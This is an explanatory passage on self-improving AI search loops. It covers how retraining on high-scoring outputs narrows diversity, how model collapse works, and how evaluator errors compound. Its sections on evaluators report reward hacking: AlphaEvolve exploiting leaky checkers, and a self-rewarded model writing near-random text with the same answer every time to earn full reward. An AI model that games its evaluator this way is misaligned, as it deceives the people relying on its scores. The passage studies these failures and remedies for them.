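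Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the recipe raise the ceiling, while others mainly affect how quickly a run approaches it. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it but slowed progress at first. A larger model passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The researchers made all of these changes themselves, between runs.

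## How retraining on winners narrows what the generator proposes

A learning curve can flatten while many problems remain unsolved, partly because each update makes the generator more likely to repeat what has scored well and less likely to propose anything else. A small calculation shows why this helps a search at first but limits it later.

### Reweighting round after round

Suppose retraining multiplies each candidate's probability by a weight $w(x)$, which is larger for better candidates, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

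$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\,w(x)}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,w(y)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,w(x)^t.$$

This assumes that the batches are so large that sampling error doesn't matter, and that the model can fit any distribution exactly.

In this example, three candidates have starting shares of 90%, 9% and 1% and weights of 1, 2 and 4, so the best candidate is also the rarest. The last column gives the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits.

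| After round | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 | Average weight | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 80.4% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 63.4% | 25.4% | 11.3% | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 39.8% | 31.9% | 28.3% | 2.17 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 18.4% | 29.4% | 52.2% | 2.86 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 6.4% | 20.5% | 73.0% | 3.40 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 3.98 | 0.07 |

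The odds compound. Every round multiplies the odds of the best candidate against the commonest by four, so they go from 1:90 to more than 11:1 in five rounds. The average weight also accelerates for a while. It gains 0.15 in the first round, then 0.32, 0.58 and 0.69, but only 0.54 in the fifth and almost nothing by the tenth. The gain in each round is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[w] - \mathbb{E}_t[w] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_t(w)}{\mathbb{E}_t[w]},$$

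so the loop lives on the variation among its own proposals. Once nearly all of them are the best candidate, there is nothing better left to favour. The refitted normal distribution stalled for the same reason, except that it ran out of variation while better points still existed.

Diversity rises before it collapses because the early updates lower the probability of a candidate that dominated at the start. If an experiment measured entropy only up to round three, retraining would appear to make proposals more varied.

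Five rounds with weights $w$ also have exactly the same effect as one round with weights $w^5$. With unlimited samples, a single strong update could therefore replace the repeated ones. In practice, later rounds help because they draw new samples from a better generator.

### What reweighting can't reach

A candidate that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its weight. A candidate with a small probability can also disappear if a batch happens not to include it. A batch of 100 samples misses a 1% candidate with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If the generator is then fitted only to that batch, it never proposes the candidate again. With batches of that size, at least 37% of runs of the three-candidate loop would lose the best candidate. With 1,000 samples, the risk in the first round falls to about one in 23,000. But 25,600 samples, the budget of the TriMul run, would still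 miss a kernel with a one-in-a-million probability 97% of the time.

Language models differ from this picture in two ways. They give almost every program some probability, so in practice the number of samples limits what they can find. They also generalise, so training on one program makes similar programs more likely, including ones the model has never written. The formula leaves this out because it treats candidates as unrelated. If retraining can take a model well beyond what it could have sampled before, much of that gain must come from generalisation.

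### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about how often that happens when they train language models with reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues argue that training mostly makes the model more reliable at what it could already do. In mathematics, programming and visual problems, they found the reversal described earlier, in which the trained model solves more problems when each model gets one attempt, but the original solves more when each gets many. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

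On a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly everything that the trained model could. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the original model's answers to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though that test used only two problems.

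Exact reweighting could not cause the fall in pass@256 during training, because it gives every correct answer an above-average weight and so should only raise that answer's probability. Small samples are a likely cause. The training drew eight answers per problem, so a problem that the model solves 2% of the time yields no correct answer in 85% of groups. Nothing then reinforces the rare solution, while updates from other problems keep changing the model's parameters. Consistent with this, drawing 32 answers instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, though the original model still scored higher in the end. Making the trained model's outputs as random as the original's also recovered only part of the loss.

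The opposing evidence comes from longer or more carefully staged training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) says that ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning, expanded what a model can solve on letter puzzles that the original model does poorly on. The paper's own experiments use families of artificial problems that call for unfamiliar strategies. On one family, staged training brought the model to a 100% success rate.

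Most such comparisons are weakened because nobody knows exactly what the original model learned before the experiment began. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a better design that also controls the earlier training, then compares reinforcement learning with plain retraining on correct samples, using the same prompts.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues accept that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the right answer, so whether an ability is new depends on the number of attempts. For a search limited to $N$ samples, any solution with a probability far below $1/N$ is effectively new. Loops can reach such solutions in stages. STaR's model learned to add long numbers after first learning to add shorter ones, and the trained TriMul loop found kernels more than four times as fast as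 the best of 25,600 samples from the original model. Repeated sharpening can lead to solutions that the original model would practically never have produced, provided that the archive or the choice of problems keeps supplying the next stage.

Training on outside material also helps. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers beat the original model at every number of attempts they tried. Similarly, SOAR's models gained much more from the pooled programs of all five models than from their own.

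### Model collapse happens without selection

"Model collapse" properly refers to the loss of variety in models that train on *unselected* output, as could happen if AI-written text filled the web and became the next model's training data. People often use the term for any loss of variety after a model trains on its own output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes common patterns growing more frequent while rare ones fade. The range narrows slightly with each generation, even with no evaluator favoring some outputs over others, because each model trains on a finite sample that misses some of the rare cases.

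Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that when a normal distribution is refitted each round to $n$ of its own samples, its expected standard deviation shrinks geometrically towards zero, even with the usual correction for sample size. With 100 samples a round, it takes about 275 rounds to halve. By contrast, keeping only the top 10% of samples and refitting removes 59% of the standard deviation in one round, so selection narrows the generator in a search loop far faster than resampling does.

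In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small language model on 10,000 true logical expressions, such as "not ( True and False )". They then trained each new generation from scratch on 10,000 expressions written by the one before. Every output was true by the sixth generation and identical by the 39th. Measuring accuracy alone would have shown the improvement but missed the loss of variety.

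Even this loop contained a little selection. The model generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words even more likely, so each generation favoured what was already common. Xie and Hu list low temperature among the things that remove rare cases.

Mixing in real data can stop the decline. Let $\lambda$ be the number of synthetic examples per real one. Bertrand and colleagues prove that retraining is stable if

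$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac12.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type, $\alpha$ measures how sharply the fit worsens away from that model, and $L$ measures how much this sharpness varies between examples. If the model type can match the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the condition requires more than two real examples per synthetic one. Each round then multiplies the remaining error by at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, which is one third at $\lambda = 1/4$. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a model that starts close to the best one.

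The real data can be the same fixed set every time. The condition is sufficient but is not known to be necessary, and one image model in the experiments stayed stable with equal amounts of real and synthetic data.

Briesch and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that fresh data slows the loss of variety but can't stop it. However, in their main test with fresh data, nine out of ten new expressions were synthetic, a ratio far outside the range the proof covers.

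This remedy only partly suits a search loop, because the stable point in the proof is the model that best fits the original data, and a generator that stayed there would never learn from its discoveries. EvoTune and SOAR get some of the protection by starting every update from the original weights.

### Alternating between two judges

A newer theoretical paper, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), models a loop in which the generator produces $K$ candidates, a judge picks one candidate $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the judge's score, and the generator retrains on the picks. When $K$ is large, this is the reweighting formula with $w = e^{r}$, and with a single judge the generator collapses onto the outputs that judge scores highest.

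They propose choosing between two judges at random, using the first with probability $q$. Write $w_1 = e^{r_1}$ and $w_2 = e^{r_2}$ for the two judges' weights, and $\bar w_1$ and $\bar w_2$ for their averages over the generator's current proposals. Each round then multiplies a candidate's probability by

$$\frac{q\,w_1(x)}{\bar w_1} + \frac{(1-q)\,w_2(x)}{\bar w_2}.$$

As the first judge's favourites become common, its denominator $\bar w_1$ rises and each of them gets a smaller boost, while the second judge's denominator falls and its favourites, now rare, get a larger one.

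Suppose a generator proposes two designs, and the first makes up 90% of its proposals. One judge favours the first design and another favours the second, and each gives its favourite a weight of 4 and the other design a weight of 1. If only the first judge chooses, the first design's share rises to 97% after one round and keeps rising. If each judge makes half the choices in every round, the share falls to 83% after one round and 58% after five, and it settles at 50%.

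The guarantee requires that both groups of favourites have some probability at the start, that they not overlap, and that everything outside them lose probability every round. The judges must also disagree enough. Let $\kappa_1$ bound how strongly the first judge favours the second judge's group relative to its own, and define $\kappa_2$ the same way for the second judge. Neither group dies out if $\kappa_1 < q < 1-\kappa_2$. In the example, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are both 1/4, so the guarantee holds as long as each judge makes more than a quarter of the choices.

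An uneven mixture can still collapse. Falahati and colleagues took an image generator trained on ten classes and retrained it on pictures chosen for how strongly they resembled particular classes, such as aeroplanes. The entropies below are in natural units, and the last column converts each one into the number of equally common classes with the same entropy.

| Judges | Entropy of the classes | Equivalent number of classes |
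|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Two, chosen 30% and 70% of the time | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Two, chosen equally often | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Five, chosen equally often | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Even with five judges, about half of the variety in the ten classes was lost. The method preserves what at least one judge rewards and little else. A search for the fastest kernel has only one judge, so its designers would have to devise a second useful one, perhaps speed on a different input size.

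### Narrowing inside search loops

In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) measured this narrowing in TTT-Discover. They ran it with an 8-billion-parameter model on four mathematical problems, grouped the working programs by the algorithm they used, and computed the entropy across the groups. They did the same for UG-TTT, their modified version of TTT-Discover.

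| Task | Final entropy, TTT-Discover (bits) | Final entropy, UG-TTT (bits) | Best reward, TTT-Discover | Best reward, UG-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inequality | 0.70 | 1.71 | 0.6381 | 0.6406 |
| Second inequality | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.8532 | 0.8563 |
| Circle packing | 0.70 | 1.23 | 2.6302 | 2.6359 |
| Minimum overlap | 0.67 | 1.62 | 2.6174 | 2.6167 |

In TTT-Discover's last round, a single family supplied 82 to 93% of the working programs. The remedy roughly doubled the entropy, but the best reward rose only slightly on three tasks and fell slightly on the fourth. Each run had one seed and only 384 candidates. The researchers also separately chose, for each task, a setting that cuts off some of the model's reasoning early. On the second inequality, that setting changed the best reward by 0.0148, almost five times the reported gain. These results are good evidence that training quickly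 narrows what the generator proposes, but much weaker evidence that preventing this finds better solutions.

Without a comparison run with frozen weights, it is also unclear how much of the narrowing came from retraining, because an archive that keeps returning to its best programs narrows a search too. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) show how much the search procedure affects the variety of ideas when no model is trained. In their system, ARTS, a language model reads the logs of earlier machine-learning experiments, decides which to build on and proposes the next idea. They sorted the ideas into eight kinds and compared ARTS with two systems that choose mainly by score. The entropy across kinds, which is higher when ideas are spread more evenly, was 1.73 for ARTS, 1.48 for a tree search and 1.35 for an evolutionary search. In a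 hand-labelled sample of 111 proposals, 45% of those from ARTS opened a new line of work, compared with 3% and none for the other two.

Juneja and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model during the search, and the entropy of its proposals rose from early to late training on three of the four tasks they measured. This may be partly because any idea in the top 30% of scores so far earns the same full reward, so the very best idea isn't favored over the others. But the rise may not last, since entropy in the three-candidate example tripled before it collapsed.

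### Training that settles on simple ideas

The clearest case of harmful narrowing comes from AI research. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's research ideas into code and runs the experiments. The two tasks were to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes and to improve a method for teaching a model mathematics. They used the results as rewards to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas.

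The average result improved on both tasks. On the mathematics task, the ideas' average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. But the best idea in each round got no better. On the language-model task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 by round 68. The first replaces one standard way of normalising the network's signals with another, and the second averages the model's weights over training.

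The reward explains much of this. On the language-model task, it was one divided by the final loss, or zero if the idea's code failed. An idea that matches the baseline loss of 3.255 scores 0.307. The best idea any frozen model found in a separate search had a loss of 3.141, which would score 0.318, only 4% more. If an ambitious idea's code runs half the time and a safe idea's code runs 95% of the time, the safe idea scores almost twice as much on average. Ideas that followed longer reasoning did fail more often, and the model learned to reason less.

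The average reward on this task rose from 0.194 to 0.246. If every working idea had only matched the baseline, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would have produced the same averages. The gain may therefore come mostly from fewer crashes.

Like the KernelBench experiment, this loop optimised for the average outcome and had no archive. On TriMul, either choice eliminated nearly all the benefit of training. Si and colleagues tried adding earlier results to the prompt, rewarding length and penalising similar ideas, but they saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped those runs early. They didn't try an objective that favours the best outcomes.

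Frozen models did better on the same two tasks when a search fed them their earlier results. The search's best method for teaching mathematics reached 69.4% accuracy, against 48.0% for the baseline. The frozen models were Claude and GPT-5 models, which are much stronger than Qwen3-30B, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of ability.

### Remedies and their costs

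**Forward KL.** With penalty strength $\beta$, the ideal generators under the usual reverse KL and EvoTune's forward KL are

$$\text{reverse: } p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}, \qquad \text{forward: } p(x) = \frac{\beta\,p_0(x)}{c - R(x)},$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the three candidates again, with $R = \ln w$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Reverse KL gives the bottom row of the first table, where the commonest candidate keeps 0.01%. Forward KL gives the best candidate 92.2% and leaves 1.3% and 6.5% for the other two. The price is that about one proposal in 13 goes to a worse candidate. Forward KL also protects whatever the original model wrote often, which need not be what is promising, so the commonest and worst candidate keeps five times the share of the second best.

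A penalty of this general kind doesn't always protect against narrowing. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to their training, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell a lot.

Islands, which are separate populations of programs, stop one successful family from taking over the whole archive. They also divide the budget, and a good idea on one island can't help the others until the system copies it across. In EvoTune and ThetaEvolve, all the islands share one generator, so an update that narrows what the generator proposes affects every island.

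UG-TTT instead separates part of the generator by training five *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to the same frozen model. Because all five learn from the same samples, they soon become nearly identical unless an added term in the training objective pushes them apart. Without that term, their disagreement on circle packing fell to less than a thousandth of its level in the full system.

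**Novelty bonuses.** UG-TTT uses the disagreement between its adapters to decide what to explore. For each word fragment, it computes

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is entropy, $p_k$ is the prediction of adapter $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $K$ predictions. If two adapters both split their probability 50:50 between two options, the disagreement is zero, because they agree that the choice is open. If one prefers the first option 90:10 and the other prefers the second 90:10, the average is still 50:50, but the disagreement is 0.53 bits. Programs with more disagreement get a bonus in training, and the bonus grows as the scores within a group become more alike.

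The system has to store five adapters and score every program with all of them. But Riaz and colleagues report that, on circle packing, the system needed 25% fewer generated tokens to match the best result it reached without the term that keeps the adapters different from one another.

In ARTS, the model lists several ideas with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one at random, because a model that picks from its own list tends to pick the first idea. Removing only this step cut the normalised score from 0.81 to 0.51 on one task and from 0.89 to 0.61 on another.

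**Larger archives.** An archive can preserve a design that the generator would no longer write from scratch, because the model can still build on a program that appears in its prompt. But extending weak programs leaves fewer samples for strong ones. Keeping more programs may also not be enough if a narrowed generator makes the same kind of change to all of them. The rule for choosing which programs to keep can matter as much as the archive's size, as ThetaEvolve's poor results with a simple queue showed.

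### More novelty doesn't mean better search

All of these remedies are based on the assumption that more varied proposals lead to better results. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption using the searches of their 15 frozen models. They measured novelty as how far each new solution was from everything the search had already tried. Neither a run's average novelty nor its initial novelty predicted its final result, but frequent improvement did.

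The weaker models often produced many novel solutions but failed to turn them into better ones. On a travelling salesman problem with 60 cities, Mistral-7B kept jumping between distant solutions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gradually closed in on one region and kept improving. Larger edits were associated with worse final results, but only because they were less likely to improve on their parents. Novelty raised the chance of finding a new best solution when the rest of the search stayed concentrated in a small region.

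These correlations are between different models, so they don't show what would happen if the same model received a novelty bonus. The runs were also only 300 proposals long, and short runs favour narrow selection, as the breeding example showed. A search with tens of thousands of proposals has more time to exhaust one region and more use for alternatives. Even so, entropy is a poor target in itself. In the three-candidate example, it peaks in round three, when the best candidate has only 28% of the probability.

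## How the evaluator limits the loop

A search loop treats a higher evaluator score as an improvement, so it can compound only what the evaluator measures. If the scores are consistently wrong in some way, the loop compounds that error too. When the generator is frozen, a wrong score affects later candidates through the archive, and deleting the flawed program and its descendants undoes most of the damage. Updating the generator also trains the error into its weights, so the model tends to repeat the flaw from any starting point.

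The reweighting formula shows how this happens. Split the score into $R(x) = V(x) + b(x)$, where $V$ is the candidate's real value and $b$ is the evaluator's error. If every update multiplies a candidate's probability by $e^{R(x)}$, then after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{tV(x)}\,e^{t\,b(x)},$$

so error and value compound at the same rate. Suppose 90% of proposals are worthless and score 0, 9.9% are good and score 1, and 0.1% are worthless but exploit a flaw that earns them 1.5.

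| After round | Average score | Average real value | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 1% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 15 | 1.47 | 0.05 | 95% |

The loop works well for five rounds and then loses nearly all its gains, even though the average score from the evaluator keeps rising. Stronger updates would only make the decline start sooner. A search that never retrains its generator would still produce a candidate that exploits the evaluator about once in a thousand, and would store it as its best find.

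### Selecting on noise

Random errors also mislead a search, because the search selects the highest scores. Suppose 100 kernels are equally fast and each timing has a random error. On average, the winner will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With 1,000 kernels, it will look about 3.2 standard deviations better.

If the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. The breeder's equation applies again, with measurement error in the role of good soil and luck. If true values have a standard deviation of $\sigma_V$, one measurement has an error of $\sigma_e$, and the evaluator measures each candidate $m$ times, the real share of the lead is

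$$h^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2/m}.$$

If the candidates' true scores vary as much as the measurement error and each candidate is measured once, half of the top candidate's measured lead over the average is real. Candidates are often more alike late in a search. Once the spread of their true scores is a tenth of the spread of the error, only 1% of the lead is real, and raising that to half takes 100 measurements per candidate.

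Training on candidates that won through measurement error mostly teaches the model noise. Rescaling the scores within each group, as both ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover do, makes this worse. If the candidates in a group are equally good, rescaling gives their timing errors as much weight as real improvements would get.

The harm from an evaluator's errors depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studies this for mathematics answers that earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If each reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$. Reinforcement learning subtracts the group average, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its size, or 40% when 30% of the rewards are flipped.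 In measurements on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, random flips of up to 30% left the direction intact. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which chose the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed the direction.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It can do more damage than a much higher rate of random mistakes. The flipping experiment suggests this is because every candidate that uses the same exploit pushes the update in the same direction. Search loops may also be more exposed than these experiments suggest. Errors need large batches of different problems to cancel out, and Wilson and colleagues warn that they can build up when training keeps returning to the same problems. Test-time training works on one problem for the whole run. An archive doesn't average errors, and it keeps a lucky score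 until someone measures the program again.

### Exact checkers can check the wrong thing

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers at the top to models that assess their own work at the bottom, and observes that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked evaluators. This is a judgement about 1,250 papers rather than a measured correlation, but it fits most of the cases here.

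An exact checker has no noise. If a search finds a function that proves a mathematical bound, anyone can recompute the bound from the function. The code still has to express the right problem, and for the third autocorrelation inequality, the evaluator published with AlphaEvolve did not. The inequality concerns functions that can be negative. To score one, given as a list of $n$ heights $h_i$, the evaluator combines the list with itself to get values $c_k$, and the score should depend on whichever $c_k$ is largest in absolute size. The published code took the maximum first and the absolute value afterwards:

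$$\text{published: } \left|\frac{2n\,\max_k c_k}{(\sum_i h_i)^2}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{correct: } \frac{2n\,\max_k |c_k|}{(\sum_i h_i)^2}$$

If the largest value is 3 and the smallest is −5, the published formula uses 3 and the correct one uses 5. Lower scores are better, so a search could do well by making the large values negative, since the published formula ignores them. AlphaEvolve's score of 1.4557 appeared to improve on a bound of 1.4581 from 2010. Wang and colleagues, who call the errors typos, report that both functions score substantially higher under the correct formula. Their own best score with the corrected evaluator was 1.4930, which looks worse than AlphaEvolve's but isn't comparable because the two formulas define different problems.

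Circle-packing evaluators differ in how much overlap they allow for rounding error. AlphaEvolve's allows none, ShinkaEvolve's allows $10^{-7}$, and OpenEvolve's and ThetaEvolve's allow $10^{-6}$. Shrinking all 26 radii by $10^{-6}$ makes a packing strictly valid and lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026. ThetaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve's original result was 0.00012, which is larger than this correction. Its lead over ShinkaEvolve was 0.00000025, about a hundredth of the correction, so that ranking is meaningful only if both packings meet the same overlap limit.

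Searches also find loopholes that nobody had noticed. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited leaky evaluators. Some evaluators leaked because they checked a condition at only a finite set of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if the code tests whether a function is positive at 1,000 points, a search may find one that dips below zero between them. AlphaEvolve does not retrain its generator, so it found these loopholes through selection alone.

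### Runtimes and benchmarks

Measured runtimes can vary between machines of the same type. Besides TriMul, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried a kernel competition for MLA-Decode, an operation used to run DeepSeek's language models. The competition used AMD chips, but these weren't available in large numbers, so the search timed its kernels on NVIDIA chips. The researchers then timed the kernels it found ten times on each of three AMD machines with the same type of chip. A different one was fastest on each machine, and none was significantly faster than the best human kernel. The human kernel's average runtime ranged from 1,654 to 1,689 microseconds across the machines. This 35-microsecond range is at least twice the gap between the human kernel and the best searched kernel on any one machine.

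The TriMul result was too large for such differences to matter. The search timed kernels only on NVIDIA's H100, yet the winning kernel also beat the best human entry on the AMD chip, running in 1,556 microseconds against 2,516. However, the competition's organisers noted that the kernel stores intermediate results at low precision, which the rules allowed but which could make full workloads numerically unstable.

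The gap between score and purpose is wider in the gene-activity denoising task. Its evaluator hides some of the measured molecules and tests how well the cleaned data predict them. The program that TTT-Discover found beat the earlier best on two datasets that weren't used in the search, so its gains extended beyond the dataset it was trained on. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the program, cautioned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights, which are hard to quantify. Results on the extra datasets don't resolve that concern because they use the same metric, which some of the program's steps optimise directly.

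Learned predictors add errors that similar candidates share. The protein searches, for example, moved towards sequences whose brightness the predictor overestimated. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, updates based on a learned reward model pointed in a measurably different direction from those based on correct answers.

### Models that judge themselves

If no outside evaluator exists, a model can score its own proposals. This can help only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the *generation-verification gap*. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of generator $f$, and let $f_g$ be the distribution that remains after judge $g$ filters or reweights its answers. Then

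$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

For a model that judges itself, $g$ is the same model as $f$.

A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed this by less than one point, because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. The same model solved 9% of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. Smaller models in the same family gained essentially nothing from filtering on sudoku, although checking a solution is in principle much easier than finding one.

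The gap also depends on the generator. When Song and colleagues kept the judge fixed and compared generators of different sizes, better generators had smaller gaps, presumably because their mistakes are harder to spot. If training has the same effect, a loop that improves its generator but not its judge gradually loses its learning signal. Improving both together didn't prevent this in their experiments. When they retrained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the models' own selected answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models cut their error rate by a larger fraction in a single round, but their gaps closed about as fast.

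Other loops reward answers for agreeing with each other instead of checking whether they are correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate on new problems as the original. On two of the three training sets, this method did as well as training with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set called DAPO, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. With correct answers, accuracy kept improving past that point.

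The self-assigned reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which guarantees perfect agreement among its answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly calculated, on a science question, that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a science question about a spinning wheel, and received the full reward both times.

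Even without this trick, majority voting can reinforce mistakes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, majority voting drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to one, whether or not that answer is correct. Taken alone, this result implies that voting never fixes a wrong majority, yet early training does improve accuracy on new problems. Wilson and colleagues attribute the improvement to how errors combine across a batch. In five models, the wrong majorities had little in common, so their effects largely cancelled and the expected update pointed in the same direction as one based on correct answers. In the first batch for one model, the shared update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the problems where the majority was wrong. Training with correct answers still gave better final results. The collapse fits the same explanation,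 because answering 0 to every problem is a shared error and so doesn't cancel.

### The cost of evaluation

Evaluation also limits how fast a loop can go, even if every score is right. Suppose evaluation takes a share $s$ of a round and everything else becomes $k$ times faster. The round then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}, \qquad\text{which is always less than } \frac1s.$$

If evaluation takes 80% of a round, generating proposals instantly would make the round only 1.25 times as fast. For instant proposals to make it five times as fast, evaluation would have to take only 20% of the original round.

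That limit applies to a fixed number of evaluations per round, but a better generator may also need fewer evaluations for each improvement. If it finds one after testing a third as many candidates, evaluation takes a third as much work, whatever its share of the total. This is how refitted distributions gain so much near an optimum. Noise reduces the saving, because each time the true differences between candidates halve, the evaluator needs four times as many measurements to distinguish them equally well.

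Wang and colleagues note that evaluation often becomes the bottleneck in searches like AlphaEvolve's. Their system ran at most 16 programs at once, with a limit of 350 seconds each on the matrix problem. If all 512 programs in a round used their full time, evaluating them would take more than three hours. More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the computing bill.

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that verification used 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the tokens that three methods spent on improving an agent. These shares leave out the tokens the agent spent on its actual tasks. When those are included, verification used between 48 and 61% of all tokens, calculated from the paper's totals. The finding is widely quoted as verification taking 75 to 94% of the cost of self-improvement, but the paper counted tokens, not money or time.

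The three methods change an agent's skills or the code that controls it, without retraining a model. "Verification" mostly means rerunning the agent on tasks it has already finished, to compare versions. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what share of resources evaluation takes in a loop that updates its generator. Training also uses resources in such a loop, and evaluation may mean running a quick program or spending a month in a laboratory.

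The study shows that verification can use many tokens and still improve accuracy very little. A baseline that did no verification and only kept a short note of lessons from failed tasks matched or beat all three methods in accuracy, and used 66 to 71% fewer tokens on average. Many of the accuracy differences are tiny. On one set of 89 tasks, the baseline led the best of the three methods by a single task. Noise may explain why verification helped so little. Two of the methods compared versions on only two or four recent tasks. If an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on four tasks has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is far too much noise to detect a modest improvement.

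### Which remedies have evidence

Repeated measurement reduces random error, which mattered in the MLA-Decode runs. With a single timing on one machine, the researchers could easily have announced a record. It takes the least compute to repeat measurements only for the leading candidates, using new timings that played no part in choosing them. Repetition doesn't help with a consistent error, such as a wrong formula.

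Hidden tests can catch a program that fits the visible tests too closely. In the fishing-net contest, TTT-Discover searched using locally generated tests, and the program it selected then achieved the top score on the official private tests. In *MLS-Bench*, hidden settings revealed overfitting that did not show in the visible scores. But a hidden test stops being a reliable check if the search keeps using it to choose among candidates. Picking the best of 100 on hidden scores produces the same illusory gain of 2.5 standard deviations.

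The evidence for preventing the loop from changing its evaluator is more mixed. ThetaEvolve keeps its evaluator in a file that candidate programs can't change, and the programs save their solutions separately. This blocks an obvious form of cheating, though no experiment shows how often it would otherwise occur. The evidence is better for self-judging models. When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model, training was much more stable than when the judge changed along with the generator, and accuracy was comparable.

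Combining several judges can help if they make different mistakes. In one experiment by Song and colleagues, three ways of checking answers gave the 72-billion-parameter model gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. For the smallest model, the combination did slightly worse than the best single method.

Choosing easier problems also delayed the collapse on DAPO. Training on the easiest third stayed stable through three passes over the data and performed about as well as training on the full set with correct answers. The researchers could pick those problems without an answer key by checking how often the model's answers to each one matched.

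Of these remedies, only fresh outside information can correct an error that all the model's own judgements share. Correct answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, were enough to choose a stopping point for training that was close to the model's peak on every test set, but they couldn't take the model past that peak.

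## Whether an improved searcher speeds up the next improvement

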